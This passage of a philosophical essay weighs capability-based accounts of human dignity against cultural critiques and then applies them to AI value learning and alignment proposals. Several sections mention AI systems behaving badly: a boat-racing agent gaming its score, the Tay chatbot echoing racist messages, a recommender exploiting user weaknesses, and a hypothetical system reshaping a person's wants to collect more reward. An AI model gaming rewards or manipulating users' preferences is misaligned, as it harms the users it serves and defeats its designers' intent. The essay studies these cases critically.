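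Kittay thinks that basing dignity on any norm of functioning will exclude someone, so she bases it on relationships. Everyone who survives infancy does so because somebody cared for them, though not necessarily a biological mother or even a woman. To call a stranger "some mother's child" is to claim for him whatever is due to any child. This account easily covers Sesha, but it works less well for an infant whom nobody is willing to look after. Kittay accepts that if no one in the community would have taken the infant in, it did not yet have equal dignity, although it may still have had the group kind. This is a serious weakness, because an unwanted child needs a claim on others that doesn't depend on being wanted.

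### Belonging to the species

Species membership is a simpler test. Sesha passes it by descent, and no human being can fail it. Nussbaum's own test, as Cano Rodríguez (2024) reconstructs it in *Building, disassembling, and reconstructing humans' entitlement to a dignified life*, requires human parents and at least a minimal capacity for activity. The second condition excludes people in a persistent vegetative state.

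Cano Rodríguez finds it unreasonable that someone in this state could lack human dignity but have a child who has it. He adds that the condition about parents would exclude the first human beings, and proposes replacing it with genetic information unique to the species. That won't work if Kronfeldner and colleagues are right that no gene is found in all humans and only in humans. The change is also hardly necessary, since everyone alive today has human parents.

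So a thin criterion includes more people than Nussbaum's, but it has two problems. First, it doesn't explain why species should matter. The philosopher Jeff McMahan ties moral status to psychological capacities such as rationality and autonomy, so he can ask why a human being who lacks them counts for more than an animal with similar abilities. According to *Evaluation of E.F. Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, Kittay replies by appealing to species membership and to a person's place in a network of relationships. But relationships alone don't distinguish humans from animals, because people also have relationships with their dogs.

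*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that Kittay and McMahan both ultimately rely on deeply held convictions about who must be included among moral equals. That seems right, at least about species membership. "Every human being counts equally" is a moral premise, and many people are surer of it than of any theory that would explain it. Their certainty is a respectable reason for holding it, but it won't persuade McMahan.

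The other problem is that no one can work out what they owe Sesha just from the fact that she is human. The director could have known this and left her where she was. To see anything wrong, the director needed a view about what matters in a human life, and Kittay relies on one as well when she mentions love and music. One could use biology to determine who is covered and an evaluative account to determine what they need, as Mikkola comes close to doing. Someone who fell below a threshold would then have a claim to help and could never lose her protection because of it. But being human would no longer explain why the things people need are important.

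*Capable or Incapable?* (Buttrey, 2020) also takes up Kittay's objection to Nussbaum, but turns to the theologian Jean Porter's account of virtue and human nature as a firmer basis. Kittay could raise the same objection to Porter's account if a person's dignity depended on how well she fitted it.

### Whether deafness is a lack

An evaluative account can also be wrong about what people lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, many professionals adopt a medical model of disability without much reflection and underestimate how far people's surroundings limit them. A social model attributes more of the disadvantage to those surroundings. Glackin points out that nobody regards being unable to fly as a disability, because human societies don't require people to fly. Ray Aldred, a philosopher with muscular dystrophy, turned up the speed of his wheelchair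 on a visit to Las Vegas while his friends walked long distances in scorching heat.

Glackin's main example is Deaf communities, which capitalize "Deaf" to mark a culture with its own languages and literatures. Many members think they are no worse off than any other linguistic minority, and no more deficient as human beings than French-speaking Quebeckers are as Canadians. Many have also fought against giving babies cochlear implants.

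Glackin challenges Thompson's rule, which infers from "human beings hear" that a deaf person is defective. Everyone belongs to many groups besides the species, and Glackin sees no reason why the species should set the standard for somebody who wants to be "a different sort of human being". Glackin doesn't claim that deafness is harmless, only that facts about the human life form can't settle whether it is.

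Glackin has a related objection to Nussbaum, who wanted a single list so that nobody would treat disabled people as a separate, lower type. Treating them as inferior examples of the same type seems no better. Aristotle thought of women that way and called them a natural deformity. Nussbaum answers that he was wrong about what women can do. Glackin replies that this does not reject Aristotle's principle, which implies that women would have been lesser human beings if he had been right about the facts.

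That is a strong argument against measuring anyone's standing by a list of abilities, but a weaker one against using the list as a set of goals. The 1992 list included being able to use the five senses, which a deaf person can't fully do, but the later list mentions only "the senses". A Deaf woman who signs can make friends, hold a job and argue about politics, so in a town with enough interpreters she may have all ten capabilities. If she lacked some of them because the town had no interpreters, Nussbaum would hold the town responsible.

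The list helps the woman less if she has a deaf baby and must decide whether the baby should get a cochlear implant. *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?* argues that we can't find out whether deafness is bad just by asking deaf people or by showing that it is unnatural. The paper examines each claimed advantage and disadvantage, but adding them up requires a view of how much each one matters.

Glackin would leave such questions to open-ended negotiation between doctors, society and the people concerned. He thinks the best standard for judging a life is usually that of the person living it. It is hard to find a better standard for Deaf adults. But a baby has no standard yet, and Sesha can't report hers, so other people have to decide what would be good for them.

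### Shared questions and rival answers

If Deaf people are a cultural minority, then any culture might share their objection to being measured by other people's way of life. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) offers a general answer from Aristotle. She begins with experiences that nobody can avoid, such as facing death, managing bodily appetites, sharing limited resources and taking some attitude to one's own worth. Since people must act somehow in each of these areas, they can act well or badly. Nussbaum calls a definition thin if it says only that courage is the right response to fear, because this fixes the topic but leaves open what the right response is.

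Nussbaum compares the virtues with thunder. People heard a noise in the clouds and named it before they knew what it was. Someone who thinks that Zeus makes the noise and someone who accepts the scientific explanation are disagreeing about the same thing. Similarly, she treats the Greek ideal of greatness of soul and the Christian ideal of humility, which can look unrelated, as rival answers to the question of how to regard one's own worth, so one may be better than the other. Aristotle thought that the Greeks had made progress of this kind. They no longer bought wives from one another, and he called a homicide law in the city of Cyme stupid because it convicted a man automatically if enough of his accuser's relatives testified.

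One of several objections Nussbaum raises to her own view is that a single question may have many good answers. Everyone can hear thunder, but in ethics experience supplies only a situation that calls for a response, and people might respond well to the same situation in different ways. She concedes that debate may leave more than one acceptable account of a virtue, and that friends in England and in ancient Athens can follow different customs. She thinks eliminating the bad answers would still be a significant achievement.

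Nussbaum considers it a more serious objection that people don't share these experiences in the first place, because culture shapes even fear and desire. The Stoics even said that babies learn to think of pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. Nussbaum finds this highly implausible, but she grants that nobody sees the world with an "innocent eye". She replies that human experiences overlap enough for people to discuss them. People from different countries can talk about hunger as a common problem, and their bodies use nutrients in much the same way.

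The last objection comes from Marx, who thought that some virtues are responses to conditions that people could abolish. Without private property, for example, there might be no place for generosity as we know it. Nussbaum leaves this possibility open for generosity but doubts it for justice and courage.

She makes a good case that cultures can disagree about the same thing, which is enough to answer a relativist who says they merely live differently. But it gives a critic little help in arguing with Metha Bai's relatives, because the two sides would first have to agree on which area of life the custom belongs to. A critic will say it concerns the sharing of scarce food, where the virtue is justice. The relatives may say it concerns sexual desire, where the virtue is moderation, or the family's worth in the eyes of its neighbours. People everywhere have to deal with all of these, but that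 doesn't show which of them should govern the case.

### Who speaks for a culture

In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) and a 1998 essay on cultural essentialism, the philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, criticises people on both sides of this debate for treating a culture as a package of values that all its members hold. Only some Indian communities practised sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, but British officials and Indian elites made it an emblem of Indian tradition. Similarly, people credit "Western culture" with a belief in equality, even though Western countries practised slavery and colonial rule.

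Narayan also notices that powerful people decide which changes count as betraying a tradition. Men may adopt foreign clothes and machines without objection, then complain of Westernisation when women want something new.

If Narayan is right, it is a mistake to say that Metha Bai's culture forbids her to work. Metha Bai belongs to the culture as much as her relatives do, and she wants to go out to work. Narayan says her own feminism came partly from watching her mother's unhappiness within the family, and not from Western books. A universalist can welcome this, since it suggests criticism of a custom doesn't have to come from abroad.

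But Narayan also warns universalists about a double standard. Americans tend to blame dowry murders in India on Indian culture, but blame the murder of American wives on violent men. Yet she estimated in the 1990s that, relative to population, American men killed their partners about as often as Indian families killed women over dowries. A list of human goods won't correct this double standard, because the mistake is in how people explain the cases they apply the list to.

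In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), Serene Khader objects to some of the values themselves. She thinks Western feminists often promote a set of values that includes economic independence, freedom from tradition and an end to separate roles for men and women. She calls this missionary feminism. Its proponents assume that only one kind of society could be just to women, and that Western countries are already well on the way to it.

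Khader still makes universal claims, but she wants fewer of them. Her central claim is that sexist oppression is wrong everywhere. By oppression she means, roughly, social arrangements that systematically disadvantage one group relative to another. She thinks critics can ask which changes would reduce oppression under current conditions without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

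A project that gets women into paid work can leave them doing all the housework as well if men still do none, and it may also make relatives feel less obliged to support a widow. Khader also thinks that people can oppose sexism from within a religious tradition, as Muslim feminists do when they appeal to the Qur'an.

Khader can condemn the custom that confines Metha Bai without claiming that a good human life includes the chance to earn a wage. The custom leaves widows hungry and in other people's power, and does nothing comparable to widowers. If a village fed its widows reliably and gave them real authority, her principle might give her no reason to object to their staying out of paid work. Kao notes that Nussbaum also denies that her universalism requires sameness, but Nussbaum would still object if the widows were not free to take a job.

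Khader's universalism still depends on some judgement of what matters in a human life, because someone has to decide what counts as a disadvantage. The relatives might describe seclusion as a privilege that spares women hard labour. To disagree, Khader has to say that food, safety and some power over one's own affairs are good for people. That claim is easier to defend across cultures than a list of ten entitlements, but her principle covers less. Like the appeal to equality in Andhra Pradesh, it gives no grounds for objecting to dirty water that men and women share.

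### What people say matters

Researchers have studied how much people in different societies agree about values. People could agree on general values, such as family or fairness, on which of these matter most, or on what to do in a particular case. Most of the evidence is about general values, and some is about which ones matter most.

The widest agreement appears in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), a study by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where the researchers could tell their view. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it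 showed that the thief was not afraid.

This is impressive evidence that societies share broad values. It is little evidence of how they rank those values, because the researchers did not ask what people do when helping family conflicts with returning a favour. The records were also written by ethnographers, who may have written down what the most respected members of each society told them.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied priorities directly, with a survey that asks people to rate several dozen values, such as freedom, loyalty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. He groups the answers under ten headings. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries with schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (which covers equality and social justice) usually ranked highest,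 and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.8 or more.

So people in many countries rank these values in a similar order, at least on average and when researchers supply the headings. The teachers and students surveyed are also more educated than most of their neighbours. The survey asks people what guides their own lives, so the high rank of self-direction does not necessarily support Metha Bai. Her relatives could rate freedom as supremely important to themselves and still keep her indoors.

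In the late 1990s, the economist David Clark asked 157 people in two poor South African communities, the rural town of Murraysburg and the urban settlement of Wallacedene, what makes a good life. Jobs, housing and education were prominent among their answers. Clark concluded that their views broadly fitted the theories of Sen and Nussbaum, but that both philosophers had said too little about the practicalities of survival and about pleasures such as recreation.

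For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit conducted about a hundred interviews in England and Israel with disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them. They first let people say what mattered, then discussed a list based on Nussbaum's. Six entries emerged as especially important: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and sense, imagination and thought. Wolff and de-Shalit also added things Nussbaum had left out, such as being able to do good to others and to speak the local language.

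Both studies found some agreement on headings and rough priorities, and the open questions let people name things the researchers had not thought of. But the samples are small and cover only three countries in total. Also, few people are likely to say that health doesn't matter when an interviewer shows them a list of obviously good things.

The Global Flourishing Study is far larger, with 202,898 participants in 22 countries. It uses nationally representative samples and aims to survey the same people every year for five years. In the first results, which Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, participants rated themselves on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, so wealth alone evidently doesn't determine how well people say they are doing.

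This doesn't show agreement at any of the three levels, because the researchers chose the headings and weighted them equally in the overall score. It measures how people think they are doing under those headings. In one item, people rate how far they always act to promote good, and a man who beats a widow to protect his family's honour might sincerely give himself the highest score.

People disagree about particular cases. In the 2010–2014 round of the World Values Survey, hardly anyone in Sweden agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, while a large majority in Egypt did. An Egyptian and a Swede who both value fairness and family can disagree about a question much like Metha Bai's.

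Even if everyone agreed about such cases, they could all have adapted to the same injustice, so Nussbaum wants claims about basic entitlements to be partly independent of people's preferences. Agreement can still help her answer the charge that her headings are merely Western, and it gives people from different places something to reason from. But critics who treated agreement as proof would also have to accept the universals they dislike. For example, Curry's list includes helping one's family and deferring to one's superiors, and Metha Bai's relatives could cite either against her.

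## What a system must assume to learn values from behaviour

Engineers who want an AI system to act on human values will struggle to write those values down, because people are bad at listing everything they care about. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of a system that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Value learning is an attempt to avoid such mistakes by having a system work out what people value from what they do, judge or say. Since nobody has to draw up a list of human goods, it might also seem to avoid the choice between a thick and a thin account of human nature.

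One way to learn values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse version, the system starts from a record of what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It can then pursue the same reward in places she has never been, or by better means than she had, which it couldn't do if it only copied her.

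A system can learn values from behaviour only if it assumes some relation between behaviour and reward. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best action. A common alternative is that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(value of the action), so that people usually choose well and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This alternative treats mistakes as random, so if someone makes the same mistake every day, the system will interpret it as something she wants.

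Chatbot developers often train on human ratings. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Ratings are a kind of behaviour too, and raters can be hurried, flattered or wrong. They also need to know what to look for. Developers often aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, ask what an answer is supposed to be helpful or harmless with respect to. If a chatbot advises a widow to obey her family, "harmless" doesn't tell a rater how to score that advice.

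### Three explanations of one record

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R measures how good each action is for her in each situation. The planner p contains all her reasoning, including her biases. It turns R into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation she could face, so p(R) = π. A system observing her sees only π and has to infer R from it.

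They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. This planner fits the observed behaviour perfectly, whichever reward function it is paired with.

Suppose a woman never applies for paid work. Each week she can apply or stay at home, and she always stays at home. At least three pairs of rewards and planners fit this record:

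| Explanation | Reward for applying | Reward for staying | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not want the work. | 0 | 1 | Picks the option with the higher reward. |
| She wants it but errs. | 0 | −1 | Picks the option with the lower reward. |
| She has no relevant goal. | 0 | 0 | Stays at home whatever the rewards are. |

A planner that always picks the worse option exaggerates human error. A more realistic planner would have her choose sensibly but on the false belief that nobody hires widows, and it would fit the record equally well.

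A fourth explanation of Metha Bai's behaviour is that she wants to work, reasons well and fears a beating. We could test this by seeing what she does when her relatives are away. If people never erred, watching them in enough different circumstances would reveal what they want, but more observation doesn't help once they may err. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the learner already knows everything a person would do in every possible situation. If Metha Bai's relatives left and she still didn't apply, all three explanations in the table would fit the longer record too. The tests that might separate an adapted preference from a sensible bargain have the same limit, because taking a widow's private choice as a sign of what she wants assumes that she chooses well in private.

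Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function always gives back the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because a programmer can write them by copying out the policy and adding a line or two. In one of these the woman has no goals, and in another she wants to do everything she does, including mislaying her keys. A believable account of her has to include how much she would like a job and how far shame or bad information distorts her choices, which makes the program longer.

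Choosing the simplest pair also doesn't distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. If her behaviour fits a pair in which she wants something and pursues it well, it also fits one in which she wants the reverse and consistently acts against that want. The program for the second pair is about as long as the first, since it needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

This matters because the system will act on its guess, and might hide job adverts from her or send off applications in her name. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the record.

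### What would decide between them

To choose between the explanations, a designer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. The designer might assume that if a woman knows about a job, can take it without punishment and keeps turning it down, she doesn't want it. Given a record of such refusals, the designer would then choose the first row of the table. The designer could instead assume that everyone wants the chance to earn a living, so a woman who never uses it must be mistaken or afraid. That assumption rules out the first row.

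Only the second assumption comes close to a thick account of human nature. The first connects behaviour with wants without specifying which wants matter in a human life. A designer must therefore make some assumption to learn what people want, but it need not be about what people ought to have.

In practice the assumptions will be a mixture. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values rank above tastes. A third is that a person's unconscious prejudices and fears should be removed before deciding what she prefers. These assumptions can conflict, even though each sounds reasonable. If the second widow thinks that the custom is right, the system would respect her wish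 to stay in under the rule about moral values, but might discount it under the rule about prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write by hand, so programmers will try out some assumptions, see what the system does, and adjust. They add that programmers may build in assumptions without noticing, by correcting what they see as obvious errors.

Their simulation of a recommendation system shows the harm a wrong assumption can do. Every day the system picks one of 1,000 videos, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and five describe how easily tricks such as cliff-hangers work on him. Each video has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and his tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and his weaknesses, the probability that he finishes it is e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

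A system that knows all ten of the user's numbers gets him to finish a video about 77 percent of the time, while one that always offers the video he would like best succeeds about 46 percent of the time. But when Gorman and Armstrong count what else he could have done with his time, the first system leaves him worse off, with a score of about −2.4, and the second leaves him better off, at about +3. The two distances enter the formula in the same way, so the viewing record can't show that a good story is a pleasure and a cliff-hanger is a trick; Gorman and Armstrong made that distinction when they built the model.

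### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is compatible with people knowing what others want. Metha Bai's neighbours, for example, presumably know that she would like to work. Armstrong and Mindermann take this everyday success as evidence that humans share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. They say their result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

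The case against simplicity also rests partly on a conjecture, that every reasonable account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. This is unproven because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. For example, a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Since the length of a program depends on the programming language, the results hold only for languages that don't give some pairs an artificially short name.

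The theorem is also about behaviour, and there may be other evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The calculation differs between the two cases even though the action is the same, so someone who could read the calculation might be able to tell which it was. Reading it in a human being would require knowing what her brain activity represents. Even then, if a scan showed that the second widow feels fear when she thinks of going out, someone would have to decide whether the fear is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it.

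Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought gap, but this seems to conflate two problems. Whether a widow wants a job is a hidden fact about her, and inferring it from her behaviour is difficult in much the same way as inferring a suspect's motive from his movements. Whether a system should help her get what she wants is a moral question, which would remain even if the system knew her reward function exactly. The problems overlap because calling a choice an error is partly a criticism of it.

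### From what people want to what a system should do

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Thomas Donaldson, writing with John Hooker, take up the moral question in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019). They accuse many AI designers of overlooking the is-ought gap, an error they call the naturalistic fallacy. They point out that "values" can mean either valid ethical principles or what people find desirable. Researchers can observe what people find desirable, but all three writers think nobody can learn valid ethical principles from observation alone.

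Their simplest example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. When users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better, because they kept to the right and it learned to do the same. But its designers had chosen where it learned, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to shove people.

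Kim and colleagues also discuss the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should save in an accident and collected over 30 million answers. Its scenarios did not mention race, which keeps any racial prejudice the public may have out of the cars' decisions. But they observe that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice, and that the designers did not evaluate people's other preferences in the same way.

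A designer could reply that the argument lacks only the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker admit in an earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that this premise would allow a normative conclusion. They reject it because most people cheat a little, and a machine that imitated them would do harm. They add that the premise is self-defeating, since people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another.

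This is a good objection to that premise, but designers have better premises available. A designer might hold that a system should help each user get what she would want if she were well informed, unless this harms someone else. This premise is openly ethical and observation supplies the facts it needs, so the argument commits no fallacy. Kim and colleagues do not object to that structure, because they also want to combine ethical principles with observed facts. Their charge of fallacy then applies only to designers who never state their premise, and those designers can answer it by stating and defending the premise.

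Kim and colleagues want to derive ethical principles from the logic of acting for reasons, without relying on moral intuitions. Under one principle, a person must be able to rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does. A thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft is wrong.

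Metha Bai's relatives would pass this test. They forbid her to work because a working widow would disgrace the family and because they can stop her, and both reasons would still hold if every family did the same. To condemn the custom, Kim and colleagues would have to use one of their other two principles, respect for autonomy or the maximisation of utility. They could appeal to autonomy, but the relatives deny that a widow's autonomy extends to taking a job.

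### Gabriel's six targets

The assumption a designer adds depends on what the system is supposed to follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compares six targets, each of which, after the first, addresses some problem with the earlier ones.

| Target | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system does what the user says. | It may take her words too literally, as happened to King Midas. |
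| Expressed intentions | It does what she means. | She may be misinformed, or mean to do harm. |
| Revealed preferences | It can act without being told, by learning from her behaviour. | People choose things that hurt them, want to control others, and adapt to deprivation. |
| Informed preferences | It corrects for ignorance and bad reasoning. | A well-informed, logical person can still want to hurt herself or others. |
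| Interests | It does what is good for her, whatever she wants. | Stealing may be in her interest, and other people have interests too. |
| Values | It takes account of justice, rights and anything else that matters morally. | Someone has to say which values, and who chooses them. |

If the second widow told an AI assistant not to show her job adverts, an assistant aligned to any of the first three targets would comply, since her words, intention and behaviour all agree. An assistant aligned to the fourth would have to estimate what she would want if she knew more. Gabriel remarks that a designer who filters people's preferences this way is no longer strictly an empiricist. If knowing more would not change her mind, the assistant would still hide the adverts.

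The relatives have preferences too, including that she stay indoors. A system that served everyone's revealed preferences equally would count theirs alongside hers, and they outnumber her. Gabriel therefore wants a further standard for preferences about how other people live.

The fifth target brings in a thick account, if an earlier one has not already done so. Gabriel's examples of what is good for people include health, nutrition, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he cites the work on capabilities. He thinks people disagree about well-being only within a fairly narrow range. That may be true of these broad categories, but Metha Bai and her relatives disagree about what belongs in them.

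Gabriel prefers the sixth target, which he defines as doing what is morally right as an individual or society sees it. This definition is risky for Metha Bai, whose village thinks it is right to keep her at home. He recognises the danger and says that some practices are so oppressive that designers may need to rule them out even where most people support them.

He argues that even if somebody found the true moral theory, evidence and reasoning would not persuade everyone of it, and that imposing it through a powerful technology could be a form of domination. So rather than asking designers to find that theory and build it in, he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could fairly agree on, and considers three ways to find them.

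The first is to build on existing agreement, above all about human rights. People in many traditions accept that everyone should be safe from violence, and a system that respected this would refuse to help the relatives threaten Metha Bai. Rights to food or education offer more guidance but have less support around the world. Codes of ethics for AI are weaker evidence of agreement. Gabriel reports a review of 84 codes that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. It also found that the codes differ on what the principles mean, and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America are underrepresented.

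The second way is to ask what the people in Rawls's thought experiment would choose. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. Someone who might turn out to be a widow would be unlikely to choose a rule that lets widows starve. The third way is to combine people's actual views by voting or by a formula. Gabriel notes that any such formula violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. A majority can also vote to confine a minority.

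These ways of finding fair principles start from the conviction that people are free and equal. Nobody can derive that conviction from a record of behaviour, and a record from Metha Bai's village would contain much evidence that people there reject it. But here, as in any fair procedure, equality can be a moral commitment without being a thick account of human nature. A designer could adopt it and leave users to say what is good for them. This is harder when users can't say, or when their answers reflect what others have allowed them to want.

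### Biology as a source of values

If people can read one another's wants because they share assumptions, those assumptions may reflect a shared biology. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) restate Sarma and Hay's proposal from a year earlier to divide human values into three parts. Some come from emotional systems that all mammals share, labelled play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. Others are human elaborations of these, such as belonging to a family or giving gifts. The rest come from deliberation and thousands of years of culture.

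Sarma and colleagues propose the division as prior information, which would let a system start with a rough idea of what people are likely to want and so learn from fewer examples. They don't claim that mammalian emotions are good. This use of biology avoids the naturalistic fallacy because it helps only with the factual problem of what somebody wants. In Metha Bai's case, a system given information about how mammals respond to pain and care for their young would assign a low probability to her having no relevant goal, and a fairly high one to her staying indoors out of fear. Sarma and colleagues warn that many findings in psychology and biology may not replicate, and they call for replication studies before anyone relies on those findings.

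Such a prior can't determine which of these systems an AI should serve, since mammals share a capacity for rage as well as care. It also becomes less useful as culture matters more. The prior applies equally to her relatives, whose concern for family honour may draw on the same attachment to the group that a critic would praise in other settings.

Hou and Green try to derive moral values from the conditions of human existence. They list five: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that rejecting any of these leads to absurdity. Valuing extinction, for example, would mean valuing a state in which nobody was left to value anything, which they call a contradiction.

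However, someone could want humanity to end without contradicting himself, though the aim would be terrible. A soldier who dies to save his friends also pursues something that will end his own ability to value anything, and there is nothing illogical about that. The argument has the same weakness as Nussbaum's defence of practical reason, since people can use a thing without being committed to preserving it.

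Anyone who wants to criticise injustice faces a bigger problem, because Hou and Green say that the five values apply to groups and not to each individual. A village can survive for centuries, raise children, teach them its customs and know enough to farm while keeping its widows indoors, and it would survive even if Metha Bai starved. Hou and Green say that a fuller reading of the five values could support flourishing as well as survival, but they accept that societies will interpret the values differently, sometimes in conflicting ways, and they leave open whether AI can serve people who disagree. At a minimum, the list would still rule out systems that endanger the species, though hardly anyone in this debate would want such systems.

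### Systems that change what people want

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's wants exist before the system comes along. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is unrealistic. They review evidence that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, which change over time and which people partly construct while making choices. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Asking people to rate an answer may therefore affect the preference that the rating was supposed to measure.

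An AI system can exploit this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that assigns a small probability to the possibility that, if it changed a person, her new wants would be her real ones. If the new wants were easy enough to satisfy, the system could expect a higher reward from changing her. It has even more to gain if she is irrational, because it could take over and make choices that are better by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model cannot represent self-determination, so it can't account for her losing it.

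Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as the problem of governing how a person's preferences develop. In their model, a system's actions affect the world, her beliefs and her preferences together. They want the system to promote her well-being, but only within limits such as these:

- It should not create too much conflict among the layers of her preferences.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
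- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

This is a theoretical sketch, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these quantities, but the limits can still be applied to Metha Bai's case. She wants to go out and is afraid to, so her preferences conflict. A system could reduce the conflict by finding her safe work or by coaxing her to stop wanting work. If the coaxing succeeded, she would look back on it with approval. The first two limits would therefore allow a system to produce an adaptive preference on purpose.

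The third limit is meant to prevent this, and it would if the baseline were how her wishes would have developed without the system. But the same baseline would also preserve whatever the custom has already done to the second widow. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. They say someone must then make further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements.

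They also discuss an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues that tries to avoid such commitments. It permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences being considered. Doing nothing always meets that condition, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it in real situations. In the second widow's case, doing nothing means leaving her where she is.

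The last limit looks the most promising, because it requires the assistant to keep the job adverts available to her without pushing her to answer them. Researchers usually measure how open a person's options are by how strongly her actions affect which future states occur. By that measure, a choice among forty kinds of tea could count for more than a choice between working and staying at home. To correct this, a designer would have to specify which options matter more in a human life.

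## How proposals for AI values handle disagreement across cultures

Designers who specify which options matter in a human life must do so for people who disagree about them. Someone might ask a chatbot, "Should a widow obey a custom that forbids her to take paid work?" The person asking could be Metha Bai, one of her relatives, or a student in Norway writing an essay. Even if the chatbot declines to take a side, its reply leaves the custom as it is. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, say that when values conflict this deeply, nobody can design an AI system without making a normative choice.

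Proposals differ in how an AI system should handle disagreement across cultures. It could represent many views, restrict what counts as a value, aim at people's capabilities or flourishing, or follow a document its developer wrote. Each approach can produce a reply about the widow, but only by relying on a commitment her relatives could reject.

### Representing many views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to represent people who disagree. Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective someone selects. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a given population would.

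Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. To find the window, researchers could survey people, group similar answers together, and drop any group that too few people consider reasonable.

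An Overton reply about the widow would give the case for obeying and the case for going out to work. This would suit the student, and it might at least show Metha Bai's relatives that sensible people disagree with them. But the range of views included depends on whom the researchers survey. The view that a widow may work might have too little support in Metha Bai's village to be included, and the view that she must stay at home might have too little in Sweden. A worldwide survey could include both. A view could then qualify on popular support alone, because the definition requires only either evidence or support.

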